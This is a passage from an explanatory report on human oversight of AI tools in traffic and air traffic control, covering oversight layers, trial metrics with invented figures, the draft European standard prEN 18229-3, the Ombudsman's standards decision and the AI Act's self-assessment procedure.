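A participation rule governs the decision at the desk, while the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* also covers the organisation around it. Oversight in this framework is a deliberate activity by people assigned and trained for it, and is judged by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene in a repeating cycle. A blank template has space to record who does this, with which signals, how often and with what authority.

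The research team filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. In the air traffic control case, AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict collisions and recommend paths that avoid them. One known failure is a recommendation that resolves one conflict but creates another.

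| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Alerts and predicted paths, continuously | Change or override a recommendation, check with a pilot or colleague, switch off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Error patterns, weekly or monthly, and serious incidents as they occur | Retrain or redesign the system, or switch to a backup |
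| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits, incident reports and logs | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend the system |

Suppose a controller avoids an immediate danger by rejecting a recommended path that would send an aircraft towards a third aircraft. At the monthly review, an engineer finds a dozen similar rejections, all in strong wind. The framework recommends logging intermediate steps such as the wind estimate and the calculated waypoints, so the engineer can trace the error to an outdated wind forecast. A compliance officer then bars the function in strong wind until the developers have corrected it. According to the case, such changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

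The case covers the decision at the desk in much less detail. It lists two ways real-time oversight could fail (unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor, and a heavy workload), but it sets no deadline, order of priority or action for when the controller does not respond. The missing clauses could require that, if nobody has dealt with a predicted conflict five minutes beforehand, the alert also appears on the supervisor's screen and the supervisor gives the task to a named colleague. The on-board collision-avoidance equipment remains the last safeguard and keeps its priority over the controller.

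The case also measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents, and secondly by late arrivals. Serious incidents are so rare in aviation that an organisation could go years without discovering that its controllers had stopped checking the recommendations.

### Checklists and trials

Langer and colleagues describe two ways an auditor can check oversight, at opposite ends of a range. The first is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could work through such a list for the 120 junctions in a day or two, and would quickly find out if the rule had no time limit or if the controllers had never seen it.

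The other end of the range is a trial in which real overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as a screen that shows the camera picture first and one that shows the proposal first.

Checklists and trials both have serious drawbacks. Somebody can always add another item to a checklist on skills, shift lengths or screen layout, and even a complete list doesn't show that anyone catches errors. A trial costs much more and needs people who know how to run experiments. Its results may not carry over to another control room, or even to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that a reliable conclusion may require several studies. They worry particularly about small firms, which may avoid AI if they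 can't tell whether they comply.

They suggest combining the two by running a trial if the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it could have done for the 737 MAX's cut-out switches. It would be safer to use the checklist to reject arrangements that obviously fail, then run a trial on those that pass whenever a missed error could injure somebody.

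Testing is manageable if the provider and its customers share it. The provider can test the screen and the alerts once, with controllers from several cities. Each city then tests only what is specific to it, such as its staffing, tram crossings and surge procedure.

### What a trial should measure

A trial for the 120 junctions could run in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, so that no planted fault reaches the street. At 60 alerts an hour, 50 hours of simulated shifts produce 3,000 alerts. If 60 of these contain a faulty proposal, for example one based on a frozen camera image, faults make up 2% of the total. That is far more than in real service, so the trial will probably overstate how well the controllers catch faults, but a trial with many fewer faults would take months.

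| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Faulty proposals rejected, as a share of all faulty proposals | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Needless interventions | Sound proposals rejected, as a share of all sound proposals | 59 of 2,940 (2%) |
| Response time | Time from alert to decision, including the slowest cases | Median 75 seconds, 5% over five minutes |
| Outcome after intervention | Minutes for which queues block tram crossings, compared with a replay in which nobody responds | 60 minutes instead of 140 |

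Reports should give the first two figures together. With these results, slightly more than half of all rejections were needless. Reports should always give the average response time alongside the slowest 5% of responses, because those are the cases in which the time limit matters.

The outcome is the most important measure, and the one a tester is most likely to leave out. Under this rule, the fixed plan applies when nobody responds, and that plan is usually safe. A controller who approves a faulty proposal therefore makes things worse than one who is absent. The replay with nobody at the desks shows whether the controllers' good decisions outweigh their mistakes. In the invented result they do, by 80 minutes. If the figures were reversed, the authority should remove the approval step and keep the junctions within their limits.

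If controllers catch 54 of only 60 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one fault in 20, the authority would need about 60 planted faults without a single miss. It should set its pass marks before the trial starts, because afterwards it would be easy to justify 90% as the target.

Three further tests take little time. The tester can plant some faults that raise no alert and count these separately, because supervision by exception is weakest at catching them. The tester can also leave an alert unanswered to see whether the junction changes to its fixed plan. Finally, a 20-minute drill at 600 alerts an hour will show whether the surge clause works and whether controllers trust it enough to leave the other junctions alone.

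Controllers should know that the trial tests the rule, not them. Otherwise they may reject anything doubtful, and the results will be a poor guide to how the rule works on an ordinary night.

### The European standard on oversight

Providers will eventually be able to follow a European standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the draft, prEN 18229-3, as the third part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It published the draft on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry in Germany until 7 October. Oversight only recently got its own part. In December 2025, the Spanish agency AESIA still listed it under Part 1, with logging and transparency.

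Parts of the draft standard resemble a participation rule. They cover a reaction timeframe, "overload and conflict", situations in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and the change to a safe state. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14 and makes the standard more like a trial than a checklist.

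The document won't replace a local rule. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. A standard that covers both hiring software and traffic lights can require a provider to work out a reaction time, but it can hardly set the number of minutes for a tram crossing.

The standard is also unfinished. After the enquiry, the committee must address the comments, and national standards bodies normally vote on the text. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explains that the Commission must then take a further step before companies can use a published standard to demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers. Using the standard remains voluntary. The rules for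 road traffic apply from 2 December 2027, about 14 months after the German enquiry closed, so a provider designing a system now should work from the draft and expect changes.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. Its enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft may help with design, but following it doesn't create the same legal presumption.

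### The Ombudsman's findings

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to prepare standards for the AI Act. The European Ombudsman described this request in September 2025 when it opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group wanted the standards committees to publish their minutes and working documents, and it wanted more balanced representation of societal interests.

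The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also noted that the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent. Her suggestions are not binding. Two days later, her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which emphasizes the suggestions more than the finding.

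Openness matters for oversight because a clause on overload affects how many people a control room employs and how long a pedestrian waits at a faulty junction. Controllers can take part through their unions, since the European Trade Union Confederation has a recognised role in standard-setting, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) follows the committee's meetings. But national standards bodies hold the votes. DIN also charges at least €105.20 for the draft, which is trivial for a supplier of traffic systems but less so for a cycling group that wants to comment on one clause.

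### Who checks road-traffic systems

Before a road-traffic system goes on the market, the provider checks it through a procedure called internal control. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this procedure applies to systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those for road traffic. It does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that assesses products.

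artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 14, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Nobody from outside has to watch a controller use the system. As *EU AI Act conformity assessment* points out, a provider can't produce the necessary evidence during the assessment itself, so any trial has to come earlier.

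In the Act's recitals, lawmakers justify self-assessment, at least for an initial phase, by citing certifiers' limited experience with AI outside regulated products. An inexperienced assessor might well make only a superficial check. The Commission can later require a notified body for these systems by delegated act. For now, a signal-control system gets a less independent check before sale than a train's automatic driving system.

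The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Market surveillance authorities can also demand the documentation after the sale and act against a system that does not comply. These powers are useful, but authorities tend to use them after something has gone wrong.

The customer is therefore usually the first outsider with both a reason and an opportunity to test the oversight. A road authority can use its tender to ask for the provider's trial results, including the faults that controllers missed, and can make payment depend on a surge drill with the authority's own staff. A city that develops its own system has no outside customer and would be assessing itself. It could ask controllers from a neighbouring city to run the trial, since they know the work and don't have to defend the decision to build it.
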